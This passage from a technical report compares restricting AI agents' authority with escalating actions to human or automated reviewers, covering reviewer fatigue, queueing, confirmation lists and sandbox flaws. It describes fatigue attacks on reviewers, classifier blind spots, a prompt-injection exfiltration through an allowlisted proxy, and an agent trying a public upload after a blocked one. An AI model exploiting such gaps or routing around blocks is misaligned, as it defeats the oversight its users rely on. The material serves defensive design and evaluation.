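Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who catches everything for the first *C* reviews, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. After *n* reviews, the catch rate is

*r*(*n*) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)].

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through with full escalation |
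|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than escalating less in all three cases. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people, so this is a result about a model of reviewer fatigue. The specific percentages also mean little for ordinary work, because Turan labeled two-thirds of the test actions dangerous.

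Turan describes the result as a direct consequence of the assumed fatigue, but it also depends on how well the guard tells safe actions from dangerous ones. If the guard chose which actions to escalate at random, escalating every action would still catch the most dangerous ones on average, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model has a 20% chance of catching each extra dangerous action. Escalating less helps only if the actions left out are much safer than the rest. A company whose guard can't make that distinction would gain nothing by escalating fewer actions, though it could still restrict the ones it stopped escalating.

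Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. Escalating only 26% delayed the attack but didn't prevent it. The attack never succeeded before about 100 harmless actions, but after roughly 250 it worked as often as it did against the stricter guard.

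### Two hundred requests in a day

Suppose agents send 200 actions to one reviewer in a day, and 4 of them, at random places in the queue, are harmful. The reviewer's catch rate follows Turan's curve with *C* = 25, so it is 100% for the first 25 reviews, averages 59% over the next 40, and is 20% for the remaining 135. The overall rate is about 38%, so about 2.5 of the 4 harmful actions get through on average.

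Now suppose the company restricts 84% of the actions instead, which is the reduction in prompts that Anthropic reports for its sandbox. If harmful actions are restricted in the same proportion, 3.36 of the 4 run with reduced authority and 0.64 go to the reviewer. With only 32 requests to check, the reviewer catches about 98% of harmful ones. The remaining harm is then

3.36 × *s* + 0.01,

measured in harmful actions at full authority. This is less than 2.5 whenever *s* is below about 0.74. So even a leaky restriction that prevents only a third of the harm would beat sending everything to this reviewer.

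The simple formula gives a stricter limit of 0.62 because it compares restriction with the reviewer's average catch rate of 38%. It leaves out the benefit of the reviewer now having the attention to check the remaining requests properly. If all four harmful actions were restricted, this benefit would disappear and the limit would fall to 0.62.

With a perfect reviewer, escalation would instead prevent more harm than restriction. Reviewing every action would catch all four harmful ones, while restriction would still let some harm through unless *s* was zero. The company might still prefer restriction if the 168 extra reviews cost more than the harm they prevented.

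Turan's curve, in which the reviewer's catch rate falls by 80 percentage points in 40 reviews, may be too steep. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' catch rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. The next table repeats the calculation with this slower decline, assuming it is steady and stops at 66%, and also with constant catch rates from Anthropic's and Yan's tests.

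| Reviewer's catch rate | Harmful actions missed when all 200 go to review | Restriction prevents more harm if *s* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Turan's curve | 2.5 | 0.74 |
| Falls from 78% to 66% | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| Constant 59.6% | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Constant 13.6% | 3.5 | 0.86 |
| Perfect | 0 | No value above zero |

The case for restriction therefore doesn't depend on reviewers getting much worse as they tire. A reviewer who is bad from the start gives an even higher limit than one who starts out perfect and tires. But with a reviewer as reliable as the radiologists, the restriction has to remove more than two-thirds of the harm.

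### How waiting adds to the cost of a review

Because *c* includes the delay to the agent, it depends on the length of the queue. Suppose requests arrive at random, at an average of λ an hour, and one reviewer completes an average of μ an hour. In the simplest standard queueing model, the average time from a request's arrival to its answer is

1 / (μ − λ) hours,

provided λ is smaller than μ. At 30 reviews an hour and 28 arrivals, this is half an hour. If restriction halves the arrivals to 14, it is 3.75 minutes, two of which are the review itself. Halving the workload cuts the time by seven-eighths, because a reviewer who is busy 93% of the time can hardly ever clear a backlog.

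The company could also use the gain to make reviews more careful. With 14 arrivals an hour, the reviewer could spend 3.75 minutes on each request instead of two, and the average time would stay at 30 minutes. Reviews may need some of that extra time anyway, since the requests that remain after restriction are likely to be harder. If the harder requests slowed the reviewer to 20 an hour, the average time would be 10 minutes.

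Each request also delays the ones behind it. When 28 requests arrive an hour, one more adds about 7.5 hours of total delay, including half an hour for the request itself. At 14 an hour, one more adds about 7 minutes. Both totals are the rate at which the average number of unanswered requests, λ / (μ − λ), grows with λ. A busy company that counts only the reviewer's two minutes will badly underestimate *c*.

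Real agents don't quite fit the model. An agent that is waiting for an answer may stop producing requests, which keeps the backlog from growing without limit but leaves the agent idle. Requests may also come in bursts, such as when several agents start work at once, which makes waits longer. Queues should still get much longer as a reviewer approaches full capacity.

### Learning to defer

Researchers have studied a similar choice under the name learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Much of the early work assumed that the person was always available and equally reliable, which is unrealistic for a large platform. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

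Their method sends a post to a person only if the benefit is worth the congestion. Let *a* be the expected loss per hour if the software decides alone, *V* the number of hours for which people will see the post, and *Q* the number of similar posts already waiting. The software sends the post for review if

β × *a* × *V* ≥ *Q*,

where β sets how much the loss matters relative to delay. A doubtful post might go to a reviewer on a quiet morning and not during a rush. Many platforms use fixed thresholds instead, and these can leave reviewers idle at one time and overwhelmed at another.

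The method also treats only some borderline posts as worth a reviewer's time. A kind of post can have an average harm close to zero either because nearly all such posts are trivial or because harmless and very harmful ones cancel out. A reviewer can help much more in the second case. Likewise, an agent's script that is usually harmless but occasionally wipes a server deserves more attention than one that always makes a slight mess.

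In a simulation where the number of reviewers switched between nine and two, this method stayed close to the best achievable result. The alternatives did much worse, including one that adjusted to the number of reviewers but ignored the current queue. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers never make mistakes, so the simulation shows only the benefit of managing delay.

They also found that software has to send some cases to people just to learn from the results. In another simulation, 95% of one kind of post was harmful, but a method that considered only the immediate benefit of a review never sent any of these posts to a person, so it got no evidence that they were harmful. A company that restricts every package installation might similarly never learn how many were dangerous. It could avoid this by having someone examine a small random sample, which would also keep its estimate of *p*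 up to date.

When a company has several reviewers, it also has to decide which reviewer gets each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that estimates each analyst's chance of judging each case correctly, then assigns a whole batch at once within every analyst's daily limit. Without such limits, the best analyst might be assigned every case. DeCCaF can learn from ordinary records in which only one analyst saw each case, whereas many earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every case.

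Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications for bank accounts, about 1.1% of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated analysts. In the main setting, missing a fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest customer. Averaged over all settings, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. But the simulated analysts didn't tire, so limiting their workload didn't affect their accuracy.

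Zhang and colleagues also model how reviewers tire. Their system, FALCON, decides who handles each case based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled that session. It learns by trial and error to get as many answers right as possible while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits. It might give the person a hard case early in the session and handle an equally hard one itself later.

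FALCON was compared with four other methods on four sets of images, including colon tissue slides and photographs people had labelled by emotion. Its accuracy, averaged over different divisions of work between the software and the person, was 0.9 to 3 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. On a set of everyday images, the advantage was about 5 points when the person tired quickly and under 1 point when the person stayed accurate, with both systems trained for the pattern they faced. FALCON also did best with the radiologists' curve.

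These are modest gains for a fairly complicated system, and they come from simulated people. FALCON also treats every case as equally tiring, which is wrong for a reviewer who sees a one-line command and then a 300-line script. It may be enough to start by limiting daily requests and planting a few errors late in the day to see whether reviewers catch fewer of them.

None of the three methods includes restriction as an option, but it is easy to add. For each action, the company would calculate how much it saves by escalating instead of restricting:

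*p* × *s* × *H* + *q* × *L* − *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H* − *c*.

It would then send the actions with the largest positive savings to reviewers until their time ran out, and restrict the rest. This method is only as good as the estimates, but it reserves reviewers' limited time for actions where restriction is a poor substitute for review.

### Actions that always go to a person

Companies can also list actions that always need confirmation instead of estimating the consequences of each action. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* says the company sorted its browser agent's actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator needed safeguards, such as explicit confirmation, for actions including making financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events.

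OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build such agents, has a longer list with three levels.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user takes over | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| The agent confirms immediately before acting | Deleting data; sending or posting messages; financial transactions; changing who has access; running newly downloaded software; medical-care actions |
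| Permission in the original request can be enough | Logging in to a site the user named; uploading, moving or renaming files; entering code the model wrote |

Most actions at the middle level are hard to restrict usefully. A payment either goes through or doesn't, and an email saved as a draft doesn't reach its recipient. In the formula, *q* is close to 1 for these actions, so restricting them mostly postpones the decision. Many are also hard or impossible to reverse.

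Newly downloaded software is different because it can often run in a sandbox without credentials, where a person's approval may add little. OpenAI's list is also less strict about code the model wrote, although that code can delete the same files. This distinction makes sense if the main worry is an attacker, who is more likely to have written the downloaded script, but less sense if the worry is ordinary mistakes.

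The list also includes some low-stakes actions, such as unsubscribing from notifications. If a mistake there costs a dollar and happens 5% of the time, even a perfect reviewer saves only five cents on average, while ten seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour costs about eight cents. But users may reasonably want to approve even a harmless message before it's posted, because it represents them to other people, and the formula doesn't account for this.

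OpenAI's guide tells developers to let the agent do as much safe work as possible and ask a person immediately before the risky step, which works well with restricted authority. For example, an agent could fill in an order form without asking anyone and stop before buying. Sensitive data is an exception because typing it into a web form may already transmit it. Each request should explain the action and the risk. It can cover several well-defined risky actions, but should not include vague future steps.

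A newer version of OpenAI's guide emphasizes limits more. It tells developers to give the agent only the operations a task needs, restrict its network access and ask for approval before making changes. One code sample allows only screenshots and a left click on a single control. The sample rechecks the control's position just before clicking, because the page may have changed since the click was approved.

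Confirmation is less dependable when the model has to request it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the test cases where it should have, which OpenAI calls an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The agent asked every time before completing a financial transaction or changing permissions, and 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages. It was supposed to refuse account transfers and similar tasks, but did so in only 89% of tests. Software outside the model could hold every payment until a person confirms it, whether or not the model asks.

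A single approval can also cover many later actions. OpenAI's *Computer Use* page for Codex explains that the agent asks before it uses each app on the user's computer, and that the user can choose "Always allow". This limits which apps the agent uses, but not what it does inside them. Choosing "Always allow" is harmless for a calculator but removes much of the protection for messages if the app is an email program.

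*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for shared scientific computers that combines limits on authority with human approval. Coding agents run large computations under the user's own identity, so they can't do anything the user couldn't do. The system also has approval controls for actions that change the system's state. Using the user's identity protects other people's work better than the user's own, since users can generally delete their own data. The evaluation consists of case studies and doesn't measure how carefully users check the approval requests.

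A short list of actions that must wait for a person shouldn't overload reviewers. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its customers' traffic, ten agents that each take 60 actions an hour would produce about five review requests an hour. A reviewer who can handle 30 an hour would answer each one in under two and a half minutes on average. OpenAI's list is considerably broader, so it would produce more requests.

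### The billing repair

Suppose a review of any of the five steps in the billing repair costs $3 and catches 60% of harmful actions, about the rate in Yan's experiment. The database row in this table uses the same $100,000 loss, 1% risk and $500 limit as before. The other figures are invented.

| Action | *p* | *H* | *s* | *q* | *L* | Cost of restricting | Cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
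| Run the tests | 0.2% | $20,000 | 0.01 | 5% | $10 | $0.90 | $19 |
| Edit project files | 1% | $2,000 | 0.05 | 1% | $10 | $1.10 | $11 |
| Install a package | 0.1% | $100,000 | 0.02 | 5% | $10 | $2.50 | $43 |
| Change the production database | 1% | $100,000 | 0.005 | 100% | $200 | $205 | $403 |
| Email customers | 2% | $5,000 | 0 | 100% | $50 | $50 | $43 |

The tests, the edits and the package should run with reduced authority. Restricting each of them costs less than the $3 review, so restriction would be the better choice even if the reviewer were perfect. The conclusion is more sensitive to *s* than to the reviewer's accuracy. If the test environment contained the live payment keys, *s* would be 1 and restricting the tests would cost $40.50, more than twice as much as asking a reviewer.

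For the database correction, running the query on a copy and escalating are much closer in cost than they appear in the table. Running it on a copy always leaves the live entries wrong, which here costs $200 if nobody fixes them until morning. That is still cheaper than relying on a reviewer who misses 40% of bad corrections. But if the reviewer misses only 20%, escalating costs $203, which is practically equal. An engineer who knows the billing system and has only one query to read might well miss fewer.

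The company can also combine the two methods. The agent runs the query on a copy, and the engineer sees that it changed ten thousand rows instead of forty. If this raises the catch rate to 95%, the total is $5 for the risk on the copy, $3 for the review and $50 for the mistakes that still get through. That comes to $58 plus the cost of a short wait, which is far less than either method costs alone.

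A person has to send the emails, and should wait until the database is corrected, or customers may read about refunds they haven't received. The engineer can check the correction and the drafts together, comparing the affected accounts with the recipients to find any customer who is on only one list.

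## How much does restriction cut the queue, and does an automated approver do better?

Anthropic says its sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The reviewer in the earlier example, whose hour was filled by 60 one-minute requests, would then get about ten. Anthropic gives no matching figure for the change in harm.

### What the 84% counts

The figure comes from Anthropic's own staff. eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code on the Web* quotes the company's original statement, which begins "In our internal usage". Anthropic doesn't say how many people or tasks the figure covers, or whether the same people did similar work with and without the sandbox.

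The reduction also depends on how often the product asked for approval before its actions were restricted. Claude Code originally asked before nearly every write or command, and Anthropic exempted only a few safe commands such as echo, which just prints text. A product that asked less often would have fewer prompts to remove.

The sandbox could have increased or reduced harm, because it blocks some commands that a tired user would have approved but also runs commands inside the project folder that a careful user might have refused. In its original statement, Anthropic called the reduction safe but gave no incident counts from before and after.

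The remaining prompts should be more worth reading. Suppose 5 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, and 4 of those 5 involve something outside the sandbox. After an 84% cut, the user sees 160 prompts, of which 4 are dangerous, so the dangerous share rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. Dangerous prompts are still rare, but people tend to miss rare targets, so the higher share should help a little.

### Figures from other developers

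*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's closest figure for how much restriction cuts the queue. In its illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed to leave it and would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Many of the 9,280 may have been actions that nobody would have asked about anyway, so the snapshot doesn't show a 93% cut in prompts.

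The reported effect is smaller for Cursor, another coding agent. Its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026). Differences in the sandboxes, the users and the earlier prompting rules could help explain why Anthropic's figure is twice Cursor's. GitHub (2026) also previewed sandboxes for Copilot in June, which isolate the shell commands it starts.

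The Microsoft-led study *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a better-defined count. It tested agents that track where data came from, as CaMeL does, and need a person's approval only when an action breaks a rule about that data. The researchers counted the total approvals needed across all the tasks an agent completed. On AgentDojo, basic tracking cut this total by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss in completed tasks. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, takes these rules into account when planning, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an existing tracking system. No people took part, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve every request on a successful task.

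Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it can ask the user to vouch for data instead of approving each action. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a sensitive action. An agent that reads the untrusted email would normally need ten approvals. Prudentia can instead ask the user once to vouch for the email and then carry out all ten actions. That is a good trade if the user reads the email properly, but one careless answer lets all ten through.

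Kolluri and colleagues also object to how researchers usually measure how much such defences reduce an agent's usefulness. The tests compare a protected agent that can never ask for approval with an unprotected one whose actions all go ahead. Some of the tasks that CaMeL appears to block might need only one or two approvals to finish.

### How auto mode decides

An automated approver is the main alternative to restriction. Claude Code's auto mode lets some actions through without checking them, including file reads, searches and anything the user's narrow allow-rules cover. It also allows edits inside the project folder, since the user can review those later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, goes to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow the action. Auto mode ignores allow-rules as broad as "any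 Python command" because they would let the riskiest actions skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that is biased towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the model evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower reasoning adds little delay overall.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, with some exceptions. The rules cover actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending internal data outside the company. The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. For instance, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't clearly authorise deleting branches on a shared server.

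Anthropic lets the classifier see the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents Claude from persuading the classifier to approve an action. It also keeps out most hostile text. If a web page tells Claude to send the project's passwords to a stranger, the classifier sees only that Claude is trying to send passwords and that the user never asked it to. But when Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up that ID or invented it.

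A blocked action doesn't normally interrupt the user. Claude gets the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of working around it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

### The first results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

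| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. A person reading every alert would still face Axelsson's base-rate problem. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the full classifier would block about 8 of them and 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be correct. Here, the agent responds to most mistaken blocks by trying again, without needing a person's attention.

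The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A better list of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this, because the classifier had already identified the command as dangerous.

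OpenAI's Auto-review is narrower, checking only actions that need to leave Codex's sandbox. It missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach. It also refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved, though some of those refusals may have been right, because users approve requests readily. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught 99.3% of attacks that planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload files. The rate fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering, but they considered many of the additional misses too minor to block.

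OpenAI's and Anthropic's miss rates come from different tests, so they don't show which approver is better. An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs ran both products on the same 72 attacks, ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review made a larger measured difference, reducing the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

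### Why 2.4% against 6.3% isn't a fair race

Anthropic's August 2026 results include a comparison from real use, as well as the study in which auto mode stopped far more planted commands than the 1,053 testers did. Between May and June, Anthropic examined sessions its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how much harm the agent did and one for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

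Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. These rates are more relevant than a count of prompts because they measure harm that actually happened.

But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and they may choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Sessions like these could make manual approval look worse even if the checking helped.

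The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the pipeline may flag the two modes at different rates. If it flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious unintended harm would occur in 0.63 manual sessions and 0.72 auto mode sessions per 1,000. The ranking reverses like this whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions.

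That could happen if the pipeline flags attempted harm. A session in which auto mode blocks a dangerous command would then count as flagged but harmless, which lowers auto mode's percentage without changing how often harm occurs overall. But auto mode sessions may also run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage, which would count against it. Anthropic reports neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

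A company could get a more reliable answer by randomly assigning new users a default mode and counting serious incidents per completed task. The existing evidence makes it likely that auto mode does better than users who approve actions out of habit, but doesn't show that it does better than a careful engineer.

### Sending a refusal back to the agent

An automated approver can cut interruptions so sharply because it returns refusals to the agent. In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused 7. Codex found another way in 4 of those 7 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. Users were interrupted 3 times instead of 720, in line with OpenAI's overall estimate of about 200 times fewer interruptions.

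The agent's second attempt may be more dangerous than its first, though. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that and asked the user what to do.

Repeated attempts also give the approver more chances to make a mistake. If it missed 17% of dangerous actions independently each time, an agent that made three attempts would get at least one through about 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since the approver will often refuse similar actions for the same reason. The added risk is still a good reason to limit retries, as both companies do.

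In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), Google researchers instead have a model write a policy for each task from the user's request and the tool documentation, before the agent starts. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy might require the agent to read the invoices first, then pay only Acme and only the invoiced amount. Like CaMeL's planner, this model normally sees no emails or web pages. But if the user asks the agent to follow a to-do list on a web page, Sapien writes that part of the policy after the agent has fetched the page.

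Software then checks each call against the policy. It also tracks earlier steps, so a payment that is forbidden before the agent reads the invoice may be allowed afterwards. When Sapien blocks a call, it sends the agent the rule that was broken and the detail that broke it.

How well agents recovered from refusals depended heavily on the task. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and software tasks, agents resolved 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo's shorter tasks, only 17 of 54 refusals (31%) were followed by an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. The AgentDojo refusals mostly blocked the task's central step, such as changing a payment, so agents had no other way to do it.

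With Sapien, agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and came within 4% of the unrestricted success rate on the full Toolathlon benchmark. Tiffany and colleagues tested security by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the policy still allowed the attack.

| | Attacks ruled out by a list of allowed tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
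| AgentDojo, four models | 83% to 87% | 93% to 95% |
| Full Toolathlon, one model | 32% | 65% |

Toolathlon's attacks were harder to rule out because they misused tools the task needed. Most of the attacks that remained depended on meaning, such as a false statement in a document the agent was supposed to write. Sapien also increased the average Toolathlon task time from 548 seconds to 679, mostly because of the time needed to write the policy.

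Sapien doesn't check whether a requested action is important enough to confirm. A large transfer fits the policy if the user asked for it, so a developer who wants a person to confirm it has to add that step separately.

### Four ways to ask less often

The May 2026 survey of 21 production systems by Wang and colleagues lets us compare these methods with older ways of reducing prompts.

| Method | Products that use it | What the user no longer checks | Main weakness |
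|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-rules | Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Manus | Later actions that match the rule | Permissions build up, and users rarely remove them |
| Sandboxing | Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot | Actions inside the boundary | Someone has to set the boundary correctly |
| Plan approval | Devin | The separate steps of an approved plan | The steps may turn out differently from the plan |
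| Automated screening | Claude Code, Codex | Actions that a model allows | The model can misjudge the risk or the user's wishes |

Allow-rules seem the weakest of the four, because a decision made in a hurry can apply for months. Users give plan approval more attention, but a plan to "install the dependencies" won't show the hostile script inside one of them. Devin partly makes up for this by also asking for approval of the finished code.

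Wang and colleagues reported in their survey that no production system had adopted risk-adaptive screening, which asks for approval only when an action seems risky enough. Their example was RTBAS, a research system that stopped every targeted attack in its tests and lost only 2% in usefulness. They noted that Codex already came close by asking only at the sandbox boundary. Their claim is now out of date because of the Claude Code and Codex features in the last row. OpenAI released Auto-review in late April, and auto mode became Claude Code's default in August.

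The survey also found no production system that used a model to compare an agent's actions with the user's request. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that companies trust people more than models. That argument no longer works, because auto mode's classifier now does much of this comparison.

Their other arguments are stronger. They said that a model can't reliably infer permission from a vague request, because the information may exist only in the user's head. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were errors of this kind. A more capable classifier might handle ambiguous permission more cautiously, but it will still sometimes have to ask the user.

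### Does the queue shrink or move?

Agents can work for longer when they prompt people less often, but their finished work still needs review. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning.

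At Anthropic's business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests. This comparison wasn't randomised either, and the keenest users may have switched first. Agents working in their own virtual machines now account for over 30% of the pull requests Cursor merges internally, according to Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026). Some of these probably replace pull requests that people would have submitted themselves, so the total number to review may have grown by less than that share suggests.

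Even a modest increase in pull requests can outweigh the time saved on prompts. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day at eight seconds each, the pace of Yan's participants, and reviews four pull requests at 20 minutes each. Cutting the prompts by 84% saves about 11 minutes, but reviewing one more pull request takes 20. The developer may still prefer this, since a single review interrupts less than 84 prompts and the team has more finished work. But total review time has still gone up, and some of it may have moved to a colleague who never saw the prompts.

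None of these figures measures how long people spend on reviews or how many bugs they miss, so the size of the shift is uncertain. By December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI had already warned in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that agents quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly check.

OpenAI responded by automating part of that review too. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher said that a model reviews every pull request in the company's internal repositories. ZenML's *Deploying agentic code review at scale with GPT-5-Codex* (2025) reports that developers change their code after 52.7% of the model's comments. That suggests many of the comments are useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the model misses. The researcher also said that even experienced engineers found it hard to judge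 the comments on code they didn't maintain, and a person reviewing an overnight agent's work may have much the same difficulty.

Actions with outside effects still need their own checks, even when someone carefully reviews the finished code, because a pull request won't show whether the agent also emailed a customer.

### Combining a sandbox with an approver

A sandbox and an automated approver fail in different cases. In a case like Anthropic's phishing test, where the user pasted in the harmful instructions, a classifier that judges actions by the user's wishes won't detect anything unusual, and only the sandbox helps. But a sandbox that lets an agent update a shared repository will also allow an update that erases a colleague's work, which a classifier can often distinguish from a routine one.

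OpenAI combines the two by running routine actions in the sandbox and sending only the exceptions to Auto-review. Let *x* be the share of harmful actions that need to leave the sandbox, and *m* the share of these that the approver wrongly allows. With *B* and *B*′ again standing for the blast radius with full authority and inside the sandbox, the average damage per harmful action is at most

(1 − *x*) × *B*′ + *x* × *m* × *B*.

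This example uses the earlier figures of $100,000 for *B* and $500 for *B*′, and assumes that half of all harmful actions need to leave the sandbox. With an automated approver that misses 17% of harmful actions, the bound is $8,750 with the sandbox and $17,000 without it. If a person as inattentive as Anthropic's testers reviews the sandbox's exceptions instead, the bound is about $43,450. The automated approver therefore does better than an inattentive person, but almost all the remaining damage still comes from actions it wrongly allows to leave the sandbox.

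It is therefore worth giving agents fewer reasons to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends adjusting the sandbox when too many ordinary actions need review, for instance by letting the agent write to a specific scratch folder. This is better than teaching the reviewer to approve the same requests indefinitely. Each addition also lets a harmful command damage slightly more, so the folder should be narrow in scope and hold nothing valuable.

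OpenAI applies the same idea to network access in its own use of Codex. *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Auto-review then has to judge only the requests that the rules neither allow nor block.

Some users still have a person review certain actions when an automated approver is running. The Nuro engineer checks Claude's code review comments before they reach colleagues, and an engineering manager at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails.

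## What can go wrong when restricted actions run without review?

Nobody looks at most restricted actions before they run, so a flaw in the restriction can go unnoticed for a long time. In the billing examples, running the agent in a sandbox or on a copy of the data capped the damage at $500. That cap depends on knowing exactly what the agent can reach from there, and people who build these systems have been wrong about that.

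### When the boundary is wider than it looks

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network limits allowed traffic to them. The designers had assumed this traffic was safe, but the servers accept file uploads from any customer. Someone outside the company showed that a hostile file could mislead Claude into sending the user's files to an attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowed list.

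Anthropic concluded that putting a destination on an allowlist grants access to every function reachable there. It fixed the problem by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. Anthropic's servers couldn't make this check because they can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. The fix is harder to apply to other companies' services, since someone has to decrypt the traffic and understand each service's requests. It also adds more custom software, and in this case Anthropic's custom proxy failed while the widely used isolation software held.

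In another group of cases, the protection started too late. Three vulnerability reports that Anthropic received between mid-2025 and January 2026 concerned code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. It now waits for the answer. This change has almost no downside, but it only helps users who judge the folder correctly.

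Users can also widen a boundary without realising it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* guide warns that access to some local services, such as the container manager, can effectively give an agent control of the whole computer. The software also merges the lists of writable folders set by the company, the user and the project, so someone who reads only one list may not see everything the agent can change. Anthropic advises users to check the writable folders after an unattended run, which brings back some of the review that the sandbox was meant to avoid.

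Limits can also become less specific when one system passes them to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would also deliver the summary to Bob.

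Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool a description of everything it can access, send or change, so that software can compare the tool with what the user approved. The software will block legitimate work if the description lists too much and miss violations if it lists too little. Somebody also has to update the description when the tool changes, which is a particular problem for tools hosted by other companies.

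### Harm inside the boundary

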